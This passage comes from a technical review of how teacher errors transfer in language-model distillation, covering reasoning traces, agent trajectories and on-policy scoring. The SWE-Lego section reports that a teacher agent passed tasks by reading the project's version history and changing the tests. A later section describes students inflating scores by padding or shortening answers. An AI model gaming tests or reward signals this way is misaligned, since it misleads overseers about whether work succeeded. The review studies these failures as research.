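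Li and colleagues replaced digits in correct trajectories with random ones, which produced statements such as "1+1=3". A student trained on trajectories with 70% of the digits replaced scored 62.0%, only 4.3 points less than one trained on intact trajectories. When all the digits were replaced, the student scored 2.7%.

The noisy-expert formula from the transcendence theorem accounts for this sudden drop. If a digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, it keeps its correct value with probability $0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37$, while each wrong value has probability 0.07, so the correct digit is still the most common target. When every digit is random, all ten values have probability 0.1 and the text contains no information about the correct one.

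Replacing digits consistently would have been a much harder test. If the researchers had changed 70% of all sevens into ones, "1" would have been the most common target wherever a seven belonged, and the student would presumably have learned to write it. Experiments with other consistent errors support this. Mason-Williams and colleagues' student models learned to write "tha" for "the" when the teacher's share of the loss was large, and *ErrOPD*'s students learned to end product lists early. Neither experiment involved long reasoning, where a procedural error, such as never converting minutes into hours, could be part of the structure the student is supposed to learn.

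### Differences in difficulty and volume

Sorting trajectories by their final answer also changes which problems the student sees. A teacher gets hard problems wrong more often, so the incorrect set contains more of them. In the main experiment by Yu and colleagues, the incorrect set was also 16% larger. Both differences could favour wrong trajectories and hide some of the harm they do. Difficulty probably mattered little in that experiment, given how well students learned from easy problems.

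The comparison can also be biased against wrong trajectories. Yuan and colleagues took one answer per problem from each teacher, so a good teacher produced few wrong trajectories. Their 32-billion-parameter student may have done worse when trained on wrong trajectories partly because there were fewer of them.

Tian and colleagues trained five students on equal numbers of correct or incorrect trajectories from Qwen3-8B, then tested them in and outside the subject they had trained on. After training on mathematics, the two kinds of data gave fairly similar results in mathematics, differing by up to 4.5 points in either direction. But on tests of general reasoning, students trained on incorrect trajectories scored 10 to 15 points higher. The researchers attribute this to variety, because correct solutions tend to follow a few patterns that the student soon overfits, while incorrect ones vary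 more and keep the student exploring.

Part of that lead may come from how the answers were scored. Before training, the Llama student scored 66% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam on which guessing would give about 10%. A score that low suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Some of the differences after training could therefore reflect how reliably students gave answers in that form rather than how well they reasoned.

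### Facts, overconfidence and fabrication

The behavioural hypothesis assumes that the student already has the facts it needs. In mathematics, the student can also check or derive much of what it writes. But it can't derive which mutation a drug targets, and if the teacher names the wrong one, a well-organised explanation based on that mistake doesn't help.

The results of Tian and colleagues fit this distinction. When the training questions came from MMLU, which covers subjects from law to medicine, all four Qwen students scored 2.3 to 5.0 points higher on general reasoning after training on correct trajectories than on wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, the gap was 4 to 10 points. The Llama student, however, scored 2.3 points higher overall with wrong trajectories. The kinds of error also differed. Gemini classed almost half of the wrong MMLU trajectories as logical errors, compared with 5% in mathematics.

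The near tie that Yu and colleagues found with science questions seems to contradict this, but their test questions differed from the training questions, so a student could have learned a false statement about one drug without losing a point. A researcher would have to ask the student about the facts the teacher got wrong to find such damage.

A student may also learn its teacher's confident tone without the knowledge behind it. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as an explanation for fabricated facts. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers encourages the teacher to guess, because an answer of "I don't know" earns no reward. The student learns to sound just as sure but has less knowledge than the teacher, so more of its guesses are false.

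The evidence for this is indirect. Zhan and colleagues tuned their teachers to mislead students, as a protection against copying. One such teacher, based on Gemma 3 12B, still answered 79% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, while its student fell from 69% to 28%. The researchers then looked at questions that students had answered correctly before this training but got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the new answers were often fluent but false. The students had previously known the correct answers, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also didn't measure how much confidence passes from an ordinary teacher to its student.

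They also found that some students reached a correct intermediate result, then began an unnecessary check and changed to a wrong answer. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the correct result in 89–95% of cases. These students had learned to check but not when to stop, which is a failure of reasoning behaviour rather than factual knowledge.

Training on the teacher's full probabilities made students less overconfident in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, and it may also reduce fabrication. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three students on general instructions, with and without an added loss for matching a larger teacher's probabilities. They had the students summarise news articles and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the articles supported the summaries. On short BBC summaries, the best settings raised the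 consistency score from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama 2, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen2.5.

These gains are small, and Llama 2 did worse on another measure of fabrication for the same articles. The tests also measured only whether summaries were faithful to a supplied text, not whether the model recalled facts correctly. For factual recall, soft probabilities can help only where the teacher is uncertain, because the student also copies the teacher's confidence in a wrong answer.

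## What happens to teacher errors in long sequences of actions?

An agent's mistake can do more harm than a wrong step in a written solution, because each action also changes the environment the agent has to work in next. Suppose a student learned to repair software from a teacher that always edited the right file. If the student edits the wrong one, the tests fail with a message that appears nowhere in the stored trajectories. With no example to follow, the student is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from anything the teacher did. Researchers call this compounding, and they use the term "drift" for the mismatch between the situations in the stored trajectories and those the student encounters.

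Drift can ruin a student's attempt even if the teacher made no errors. Teacher errors add a second problem, and most remedies for one do little about the other.

### The classical bound

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a classical result from imitation learning to language-model agents. A task takes $H$ steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, depending on how bad the agent's situation is. In situations the teacher reaches, the student picks a different action from the teacher with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

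Until its first deviation, the student is in exactly those situations, so the chance that it has deviated before step $t$ is at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every step after a deviation costs 1. Adding up the steps gives a bound on the student's total expected cost $C_\theta$ in terms of the teacher's, $C_T$:

$$C_\theta \;\le\; C_T + \sum_{t=1}^{H}(t-1)\,\varepsilon \;=\; C_T + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

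If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.045 for a task of 10 steps and at most 4.95 for a task of 100. Making the task ten times longer multiplies the bound by 110. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the cost itself can grow this fast, even in a problem with only three states.

### When the growth disappears

Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that training on the logarithmic loss (the usual cross-entropy) can avoid this growth. Let $\rho$ be the probability that student and teacher disagree anywhere in a trajectory. The student can lose reward only when they disagree, and then it loses at most $R$, the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, so its average shortfall is at most $R\rho$. Both models are in the same situations until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is acting. The extra factor of $H$ in the classical argument comes from switching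 from the teacher's situations to the student's, which this proof doesn't need to do.

For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they obtain

$$J_T - J_\theta \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J_T$ and $J_\theta$ are the average rewards of teacher and student, $n$ is the number of stored trajectories, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of forms the student can take. The length $H$ does not appear. If the logarithm is 20 and the task is simply passed or failed, so that $R=1$, then 1,000 trajectories limit the shortfall to 16 percentage points, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000.

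The result depends on three conditions. First, the total reward must have a fixed cap. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R=H$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length, though not with its square. Second, the student must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because with separate parameters for each step $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. Third, the student must be able to represent the teacher exactly, which a small student of a large teacher often cannot do.

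Most language-model teachers sample their actions instead of always choosing the same one. With such teachers, the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. It still doesn't depend on length if the total reward has a fixed cap. If every step can earn a reward, however, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that even live access to the teacher cannot prevent this in general.

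In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's shortfall stayed the same or fell slightly as episodes got longer. They still expect offline imitation to be unstable in practice, where the conditions may not hold.

Like the total variation bound, both results limit only how far the student falls short of its teacher, not the teacher's own errors.

### Faults inside successful trajectories

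Outcome filtering removes trajectories that fail, but successful ones can still contain many faulty steps. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model repair software in up to 100 turns per task. The teacher often made invalid calls to its editing tool, such as a request for lines 345 to 381 of a file with only 380 lines. It also tried to read its task list when the file did not exist. The final tests check only the repaired program, so a trajectory with such errors can pass. A student that trains on the whole trajectory then learns the invalid calls as well as the repair.

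Tao and colleagues prevented some of these faults while collecting the data. Automatically correcting malformed calls shortened the average trajectory from 66.6 to 62.5 turns, and removing the task-list tool shortened it from 65.5 to 62.5. They also found that some of the teacher's successes were not genuine. The teacher sometimes looked up the solution in the project's version history, so they hid that history. It also sometimes changed the tests. Discarding about 500 such low-quality successes raised the student's score from 40.4% to 41.0%.

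### Habits that work only for the teacher

A habit that is harmless for a teacher can still cause a student to fail. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an entry in a simulated robotics competition. In the hardest task, a robot arm had to insert letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 millimetres of clearance. The teacher was a script that read exact positions from the simulator and almost always succeeded. The student received only a camera image, the positions of the arm's joints and the version of the task, and it had no memory. It planned 32 actions at a time, carried out the first 8, then planned again from new inputs.

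The script paused for up to 13–25 steps to let the arm settle. During a pause, the image hardly changed and the stored action was "hold". When the student reached such a position, it held still for 8 steps, received the same image and held again, because its input didn't show how long it had waited. One version of the student failed all 240 attempts, typically by holding a correctly inserted peg until time ran out. The team limited the script's pauses to 3 steps and had it release the peg as soon as it was in place, and the stalls disappeared.

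In another task, the script always began pushing a switch from 4 centimetres above it. The student learned to move 4 centimetres rather than to move to the switch, so a starting height off by 10 millimetres led to a push off by 11. The team then varied the starting distance and shortened the pauses. Successes rose from 439 to 497 out of 500, though the new data set was also twice as large.

Since the script repeated these habits in every demonstration, more demonstrations of the same kind would not have averaged them out. Changing the script was more effective. In the peg task, one revision raised the student's successes from 34 to 61 out of 80, with 6% less training data.

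### Masking faulty steps

A developer who can identify a faulty step can keep it in the trajectory but remove it from the loss. Let $a_i$ be the tokens the agent writes in step $i$ and $h_i$ everything that came before. Let $m_i$ be 0 for a faulty step and 1 for any other. The loss is then

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \,\log p_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The faulty step and the resulting error message still remain in the student's context, so the student can learn the correction that follows without learning to make the mistake. If the developer deleted the faulty step instead, the student would see the correction without the mistake it fixes.

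Tao and colleagues used a program to find error messages in the environment's output and mask the action that caused each one. They did not mask actions that ran tests or tried to reproduce the reported bug, since those are useful even when they fail. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, masking raised the score of an eight-billion-parameter student from 40.2% to 42.2% and a 32-billion-parameter student from 50.4% to 52.6%. Both students had trained on easier tasks first. Without that ordering, masking raised their scores by 2.4 and 3.0 points. A gain of two points is only ten issues, but masking improved the score in all four comparisons.

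This kind of masking addresses only teacher errors that produce a message. The student still learns to imitate the teacher's needless steps and any edits that break something without a visible sign.

Masking can also apply to a student's mistakes. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (May 2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on half of a collection of expert trajectories and had it attempt the remaining tasks. A larger Qwen model checked each action and, when it judged one wrong, explained the mistake and supplied a correction. The researchers kept 708 successful trajectories with such corrections, masked the wrong actions, and retrained the original model on these trajectories and the first half of the expert data.

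The new model's average reward over five test sets was 0.672, compared with 0.636 for a model trained on the whole expert collection. Without masking, the new model's average was 0.665, so most of the gain came from the corrections. On one of the five sets, household tasks similar to those in training, masking lowered the reward from 0.816 to 0.716. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do little harm in these tasks, and that a student that has learned some wrong actions explores more.

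### Why flawless demonstrations don't show recovery

A student cannot learn how to correct mistakes from a demonstration that contains none. In October 2026, Gao, Zou and Marttinen measured how often agents' histories contain uncorrected mistakes in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*. The teacher and student began as the same model, but the teacher also received written guidance on how to do the tasks. Other language models examined histories sampled from four environments, including household tasks and online shopping. They found an uncorrected mistake in 82.7–85.0% of the student's histories and 14.0–19.1% of the teacher's.

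When the teacher chose the next action in a student history with such an error, it recognised the error 77–81% of the time. In 83–85% of those cases, it corrected the error or took a suitable step towards doing so. Overall, an estimated 54–56% of the training examples from student histories contained a useful correction, compared with an estimated 11–14% of those from teacher histories. But in about a third of the student histories with an error, the teacher missed it or responded badly, and the student then learns from that failure.

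Training on the teacher's actions in student histories gave a higher success rate than training on full teacher trajectories in 10 of 12 comparisons, by at most 3.9 points. The clearest difference was in how often students repeated a failed action. With an eight-billion-parameter model, this happened in 9% of trajectories for students trained on their own histories and 20% for students trained on the teacher's. But the students trained on their own histories broke explicit task rules more often, in 7% of trajectories compared with 2%.

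A developer who controls the teacher can also have it make mistakes on purpose. In the peg task, the robotics team had the script start some descents with the peg misaligned, then masked those steps from the loss but kept the recovery steps. The script also varied its grip by up to 6 millimetres, because the student rarely gripped the peg exactly where it had planned to.

### Letting the teacher take over

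Gao and colleagues collected new student histories throughout training, but a developer can also collect recovery examples once and store them. A first student learns from ordinary demonstrations and then attempts some tasks. The teacher takes over partway through each attempt. The final student trains on the teacher's steps, with the first student's earlier steps as context.

In theory, such training can limit compounding. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the student disagrees with the teacher with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in the situations the student itself reaches, its extra cost is at most $H\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.1 instead of 4.95. However, the two bounds measure $\varepsilon$ in different situations. Matching the teacher may be much harder after the student has made mistakes than when it has made none, so the real improvement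 can be smaller.

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, compared several kinds of teacher involvement, starting each from the same 12,180 attempts by a 2.5-billion-parameter student. They tested the results on tasks that require several rounds of tool use.

| What the teacher does | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the student before this training) | – | 14.25% |
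| Scores each token the student wrote | 12,180 | 19.00% |
| Writes only the next turn | 59,377 | 24.88% |
| Finishes the task | 10,967 | 30.75% |
| Finishes the task, with only verified completions kept | 4,082 | 16.50% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that once a wrong action has produced an invalid result, advice on individual tokens can't undo the result. A teacher that finishes the task can show the student the whole recovery.

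Keeping only verified completions removed almost all of the benefit. Only 37.2% of completions passed the check, and the researchers blame the loss of difficult recoveries. But the filtered set also had only about a quarter as many tokens to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether unsuccessful completions would be better than the same number of successful ones.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports smaller effects from filtering. Keeping only the successful completions changed accuracy by −0.25 points on a question-answering test and by +1.21 points on household tasks, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

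The same experiments show that the teacher doesn't have to finish the task. On 70 command-line tasks, letting it continue for three steps scored 7.8 points higher than letting it take one, and about as well as letting it finish. The three-step version also scored 5.4 points higher than the best student trained only on full demonstrations, at 83% lower teacher cost. With so few tasks, though, the true advantage over that student could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10.4 points.

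Longer takeovers can also bring in more teacher errors. When the teacher took over only from failed attempts and had to succeed, discarding everything after the teacher's third step removed only 1.6% of the training tokens for the question-answering test, yet accuracy rose by 0.34 points. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* suggests that these late steps often come from a teacher that struggled before it succeeded, which would make them poor examples.

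Takeovers mainly address drift. The same teacher provides the corrections, so its systematic errors remain, and the corrections may also conflict with its demonstrations. In the peg task, the script's takeovers first moved the gripper up by 2 centimetres, while its demonstrations moved it straight down. The student often got stuck hovering 1.5 to 2 centimetres above the peg, where the learned upward and downward movements cancelled out. This accounted for 48 of 83 failures in one test. After the team changed the takeovers to continue from the current height and collected one more round of them, failures to grasp the peg fell from 88 to 11 in 480 attempts.

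Lyu and colleagues' method also checks the teacher. The student attempts the whole task, and if it fails, the teacher replaces only the earliest wrong step. The student then continues on its own, with further corrections if it needs them. The researchers keep the trajectory only if the student eventually succeeds, which gives some evidence that the corrections were sound. The check is indirect, since a student can sometimes succeed despite a bad correction.

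### Reweighting towards what the student would write

Drift also affects written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues, whose mathematics student became less accurate after training on correct trajectories, reduce it without collecting any attempts by the student. They multiply the training gradient for each teacher token $y_t$ by the weight

$$r_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_\theta(y_t) + p_T(y_t)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the prefix. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.1. If both give it 0.9, the weight is 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the parts of the teacher's text that the student might have written itself.

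This weighting improved the student's score on MATH500 but slightly lowered it on GSM8K, from 83.5% to 83.0%. Solutions to GSM8K problems are shorter, so drift has less time to build up. The weighting also made the student's writing more orderly. On MATH test problems that students solved both with and without it, the average solution shrank from 4,383 to 1,358 characters, and the share of solutions with several conflicting final answers fell from 75% to zero. An on-policy method that had the student write new text during training scored 62.8% on MATH500, almost the same as the 62.6% with weighting, but used about 16 times as much computing time.

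The weights do not depend on whether a token is correct. If the teacher confidently writes a wrong token that has low probability under the student, the token's low weight makes the student less likely to learn the error. But a correct step that the student has not yet learned also gets a low weight, and a mistake that both models make gets a higher one. Reweighting therefore addresses drift but cannot reliably separate the teacher's errors from knowledge the student lacks.

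## Does it help if the teacher scores the student's own attempts?

In on-policy distillation, the student writes every trajectory it trains on, and the teacher only scores them. Training therefore covers the situations the student reaches, which directly addresses drift. Students often improve a lot, even though the teacher's scores are a poor guide to which attempts are right, and researchers disagree about why.

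### How scores become rewards

Each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Reinforcement learning usually rewards an attempt for its result, but this reward does not depend on the result. In the live form of the method, the updated student answers new prompts after each round of training, and the teacher scores those answers too.

The offline form reuses one set of stored scores throughout training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that this makes the quality of the scores matter more, and proposes weighting trajectories by how learnable they are.

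### Lightning OPD

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues published Lightning OPD, a two-stage offline method. The student first trains on answers the teacher wrote, as in ordinary offline distillation. It then answers each prompt in a new set once; one such set had 17,000 competition math problems. The teacher scores every token of these answers, and the student trains on the stored scores for 150 steps. On math and coding tests, this worked about as well as having a live teacher score answers during training. The method also worked for a 30-billion-parameter student on a single machine with eight GPUs, where a live teacher would not fit in memory.

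Stored attempts go out of date as the student changes, but Wu and colleagues found that it changes only modestly in this stage. They also prove a limit on the damage. Let $g_{\text{live}}$ and $g_{\text{stored}}$ be the average updates the two methods would make to the same student $\theta$. Then

$$\|g_{\text{live}} - g_{\text{stored}}\| \;\le\; G\,\sigma_A\,\sqrt{\chi^2(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{start}})}$$

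where $G$ limits how strongly the student's log-probabilities respond to its parameters, $\sigma_A$ limits the size of the scores, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the student has moved from the version that wrote the attempts. The last factor is zero at the start, so the first updates agree on average. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, both updates also vanish once it matches the teacher.

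### Using the same teacher in both stages

Wu and colleagues found that Lightning OPD works well only if the same teacher writes the first-stage answers and gives the second-stage scores, a condition they call teacher consistency. Developers often break this condition because they fine-tune on the best answers they can find and then score with a different model.

The first stage moves the student towards the first teacher's way of writing, which a second teacher may then penalise even where the content is correct. For each token, changing the teacher changes the score by the difference between the two teachers' log-probabilities. If $\sigma_\Delta$ limits the size of these differences over an answer, the change biases the update by at most $G\sigma_\Delta$. With stored attempts, this bias can persist throughout training because the text never changes, whereas a live student gradually starts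 writing in a way that suits the second teacher.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the evidence of harm comes from experiments. With live scoring, students with matched teachers scored 0.4 to 4.2 points higher on the AIME 2024 competition problems than students with mismatched ones. The test has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. For an eight-billion-parameter student trained on Qwen3-32B's answers, switching to QwQ-32B for scoring lowered results by 3.7 points with live scoring and 6.8 with stored scores.

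Using the same teacher for both the answers and the scores also has a disadvantage that these tests do not measure. The teacher's systematic errors are present in both stages, and there are no scores from a second teacher with different errors to contradict them.

### Where stored scores fall short

*Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Lightning OPD made students worse at agentic search, in which a model queries a search tool several times to answer a question. Both stages used the same teacher. The table gives average accuracy for mathematics and, for search, average F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

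| Task | Student | Teacher | After fine-tuning | Live scores | Stored scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Mathematics (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 50.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Search (Sun and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 47.8 | 49.6 | 44.5 |
| Search (Sun and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 48.4 | 42.1 |

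The same teachers improved the student when they scored its attempts live, so teacher errors cannot be the main cause. Sun and colleagues found that, before this stage, teacher and student disagreed more in search than in mathematics, with average scores of −0.48 and −0.15 respectively for the Qwen3-32B teacher. Training with stored scores also made the student less certain about its next token and moved it further from the teacher.

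They trace this to the store having a score for only one token at each position. Suppose the student gives the stored token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.5. Training lowers the student's probability towards 0.5, but the store doesn't show which tokens should get the other 0.3. The student can match the stored scores while spreading that 0.3 over many poor alternatives. With live scoring, the student would sometimes write those alternatives, and the teacher would score them too.

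When Sun and colleagues stored the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected positions, average F1 rose to 50.5 with one teacher and 49.5 with the other, slightly above live scoring, at about a tenth of the computing time. This supports their explanation, although they also changed the loss. They don't prove that training goes wrong the way they describe, or that the flatter probabilities caused the lower F1.

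### Agreement on wrong answers

A score near zero means that the teacher and student assign a token about the same probability. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether such a score can be read as approval, using 1,024 answers that Qwen3-8B gave to mathematics problems, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Ma counted a token as agreement if the teacher's probability was roughly between 55% and 165% of the student's. The table divides all the tokens by agreement and by whether the final answer was right.

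| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 24.58% | 67.84% |
| Models disagree | 1.61% | 5.96% |

In total, 67.84% of tokens were agreement on failure, and a second pair of models gave 67.68%. These figures overstate the problem, because the student got only 36% of answers right, its wrong answers were longer, and many tokens in a wrong answer are sound. The rates of agreement are more informative, at 92% in wrong answers and 94% in right ones. On problems that the teacher had solved in all four of its own attempts, agreement on failure fell to 14.76% of tokens, mainly because 87% of the student's answers were right. The rates of agreement barely changed, at 93% and 94%.

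Disagreement between student and teacher is no better as a warning sign. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, averaged the disagreement between Qwen3-1.7B and an eight-billion-parameter teacher over each answer. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, this average identifies the wrong one 49–50% of the time in mathematics, which is about chance, and 60% of the time in programming. The student had already been trained by distillation, which may have removed some of the more informative disagreements. DiffGate uses a verifier to decide which attempts receive the teacher's guidance.

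### Teachers that follow the student's mistake

A teacher agrees with a student on failed attempts partly because it continues from whatever the student has written. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how much this matters. The researchers took 150 wrong answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter student, cut each one off at several points, and had a four-billion-parameter teacher complete the answer 16 times from each point.

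For 85 of these answers, the teacher solved the problem at least half the time when it started from scratch. On those problems, it was right in 82% of its attempts from scratch but only 29% when it continued from about seven-eighths of the student's answer. Of those continuations, 35% ended in the same wrong answer as the student's, compared with 1% of the attempts from scratch. The teacher was right in at least 93% of its attempts when it continued from correct answers, so length alone did not cause the drop.

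A student that copied the teacher perfectly from such a point would also be right only 29% of the time. About a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher finished correctly less than 20% of the time. Some of these points were in problems the teacher could rarely solve anyway.

The teacher could still recognise many of the mistakes it followed. When the researchers asked it to find errors in the same prefixes, 73–81% of the errors it named were real, whether or not it could continue the prefixes correctly. The researchers didn't measure how many errors it missed. They use the teacher's ability to find errors in a critique-guided version of the method.

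### Scores that favour the wrong answer

A teacher can also give a wrong answer a higher total score than a right answer to the same question. Zhan and colleagues compared such pairs, all written by Qwen3-1.7B, using three larger Qwen3 teachers. The wrong answer scored higher on 35–39% of mathematics problems, 47–50% of MMLU-Pro questions and 60–66% of questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level set. The largest teacher did worst on SuperGPQA. With Gemma models, the SuperGPQA figure was only about 38%. Total scores also depend on answer length, which may explain some of these results.

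The most accurate teacher can even produce the worst student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student with four teachers. The most accurate teacher was a four-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, but on average it scored the student's wrong answers higher than the right ones. Its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained the same way. That teacher's scores were also misleading at first, but they became more useful as the student changed.

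They also found that a student can raise its average score by changing the length of its answers. Suppose a wrong answer of 500 tokens has a total score of −50, or −0.1 per token. Adding 500 filler tokens that each score zero raises the average to −0.05. In one run, answers grew until they reached the length limit, and in another they shrank to a confident opening sentence. In both runs, the average score rose while accuracy fell. Limiting the size of individual scores prevented this.

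### Students that improve anyway

Students often do well even though the scores are so unreliable. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (August 2026), Ding and Zhang looked only at the tokens of the final answer, where a program can check what the score should be. They called a score noisy if it was positive for a wrong answer or negative for a right one. The share of noisy scores was 30.6% for a teacher with four billion parameters and 50.6% for one with 235 billion. The largest teacher gave negative scores to almost everything, including 97.8% of the right answers.

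They then trained one student on all its attempts, another only on attempts with noisy scores, and a third only on the rest. All three reached about the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so correct scores on the final answer aren't essential. Scores on the reasoning may still matter, because the final answer is only a few tokens out of hundreds or thousands.

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (October 2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues varied the problems instead. They trained each student on either 7,000 problems that its candidate teachers had solved or 7,000 that those teachers had failed. The table gives the change in average accuracy over six competition tests.

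| Student | Teacher | Trained on solved problems | Trained on failed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The choice of teacher made a large difference, even though it made almost no difference whether the teacher could solve the training problems. The two useful teachers had extra reinforcement learning, whereas the others had been trained in much the same way as their students. The researchers counted a problem as failed after a single wrong attempt by each teacher, so the failed problems probably include some that the teachers could sometimes solve.

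### What might the student be learning?

Ding and Zhang suggest that the student mostly learns to avoid its own improbable tokens. More than half of all tokens had scores so close to zero that they hardly affected training. Training only on the 20% of tokens the student had found least probable worked about as well as training on all of them. When Ding and Zhang removed the teacher and gave each of these tokens a fixed score of −0.5, the student still improved about as much. A fixed score of +0.2 made it produce gibberish.

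Lowering the probability of unlikely tokens raises that of the likely ones, which resembles sampling at a lower temperature. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained student solved about as many problems as the trained ones, so training mainly helped the student find solutions in fewer attempts. The evidence is mixed, however, because Qwen3's developers found that on-policy distillation also increased the number of problems solved within 64 attempts.

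The fixed-score experiment shows that this student could improve without a teacher, but it doesn't show that teachers never contribute. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, has a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which the researchers had switched off. Its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens during training, so it may partly have returned to a way of reasoning it had already learned. The theory also doesn't readily explain why one teacher in the table above raised the same model's accuracy by 13 points and another by about one.

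Yang, Tang and colleagues propose that students learn where in a solution to keep several continuations open and where to commit to one, as a good reasoner does. To test this, they adjusted how spread out the student's own probabilities were at each position to match a successful teacher's uncertainty, without changing the ranking of the tokens. Scores from this artificial teacher raised the student's accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the real teacher. The student's unaltered probabilities would have taught it nothing, so the gain must have come from information about where to be uncertain. In the reverse test, a successful teacher given the wrong pattern of uncertainty still produced most of its usual gain, so its choice of tokens also matters.

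In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separate skills from facts with invented arithmetic. A fact is a random table that assigns a digit to every pair of digits, and a skill is combining several results in a branching calculation. Students that learned from a teacher with the extra skill solved 79% of calculations with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had nothing new to teach. Students of a teacher that knew extra tables answered only 13% of simple questions about those tables correctly.

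This would explain why a teacher's wrong answers do little harm in mathematics, since the student mainly learns how to organise its work. It also fits the similar results for students that train on incorrect traces. Because the tables are arbitrary, false facts would presumably pass to the student as poorly as true ones.

### Errors the student already makes

The direction of the KL divergence helps to explain this difference. Suppose the student makes an error with probability $p$ and the teacher makes it with probability $q$. *ErrOPD* shows that training changes the log-odds of the error at a rate proportional to

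$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad q-p$$

The first expression applies to reverse KL, the basis of the usual scores, and the second to forward KL. For $p = 0.0007$ and $q = 0.2$, the first is about 0.004 and the second about 0.2. The student hardly ever writes the error, so the teacher's scores rarely reinforce it under reverse KL. With forward KL, the student learns from the teacher's own choices and, by this calculation, picks up the error almost fifty times as fast.

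When teachers ended lists early in about 20% of samples, forward KL raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points in 42 training steps, while reverse KL raised them by less than 0.05 percentage points. Tang and Yang likewise found that forward KL restored much of the transfer of facts.

Reverse KL only delays such errors, though. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students learned to end lists early. An error that the student already makes can spread quickly even in a short run. Qwen3 students that initially made one such error in 0.11% of samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. On-policy scoring therefore protects somewhat against mistakes that only the teacher makes, but much less against mistakes that both models make, which are common when the models are related.

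### When the teacher's preferences matter

The teacher's scores do contain useful corrections. In another paper called *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) replaced the student's token with the teacher's at points where the two disagreed. Repeated replacements raised accuracy from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. Choosing the points by the size of the disagreement worked 15–18 percentage points better than choosing them at random. This is compatible with the teacher's tendency to follow mistakes, because repeated corrections can keep a mistake out of the prefix. In distillation, by contrast, the teacher scores the whole faulty attempt without changing it.

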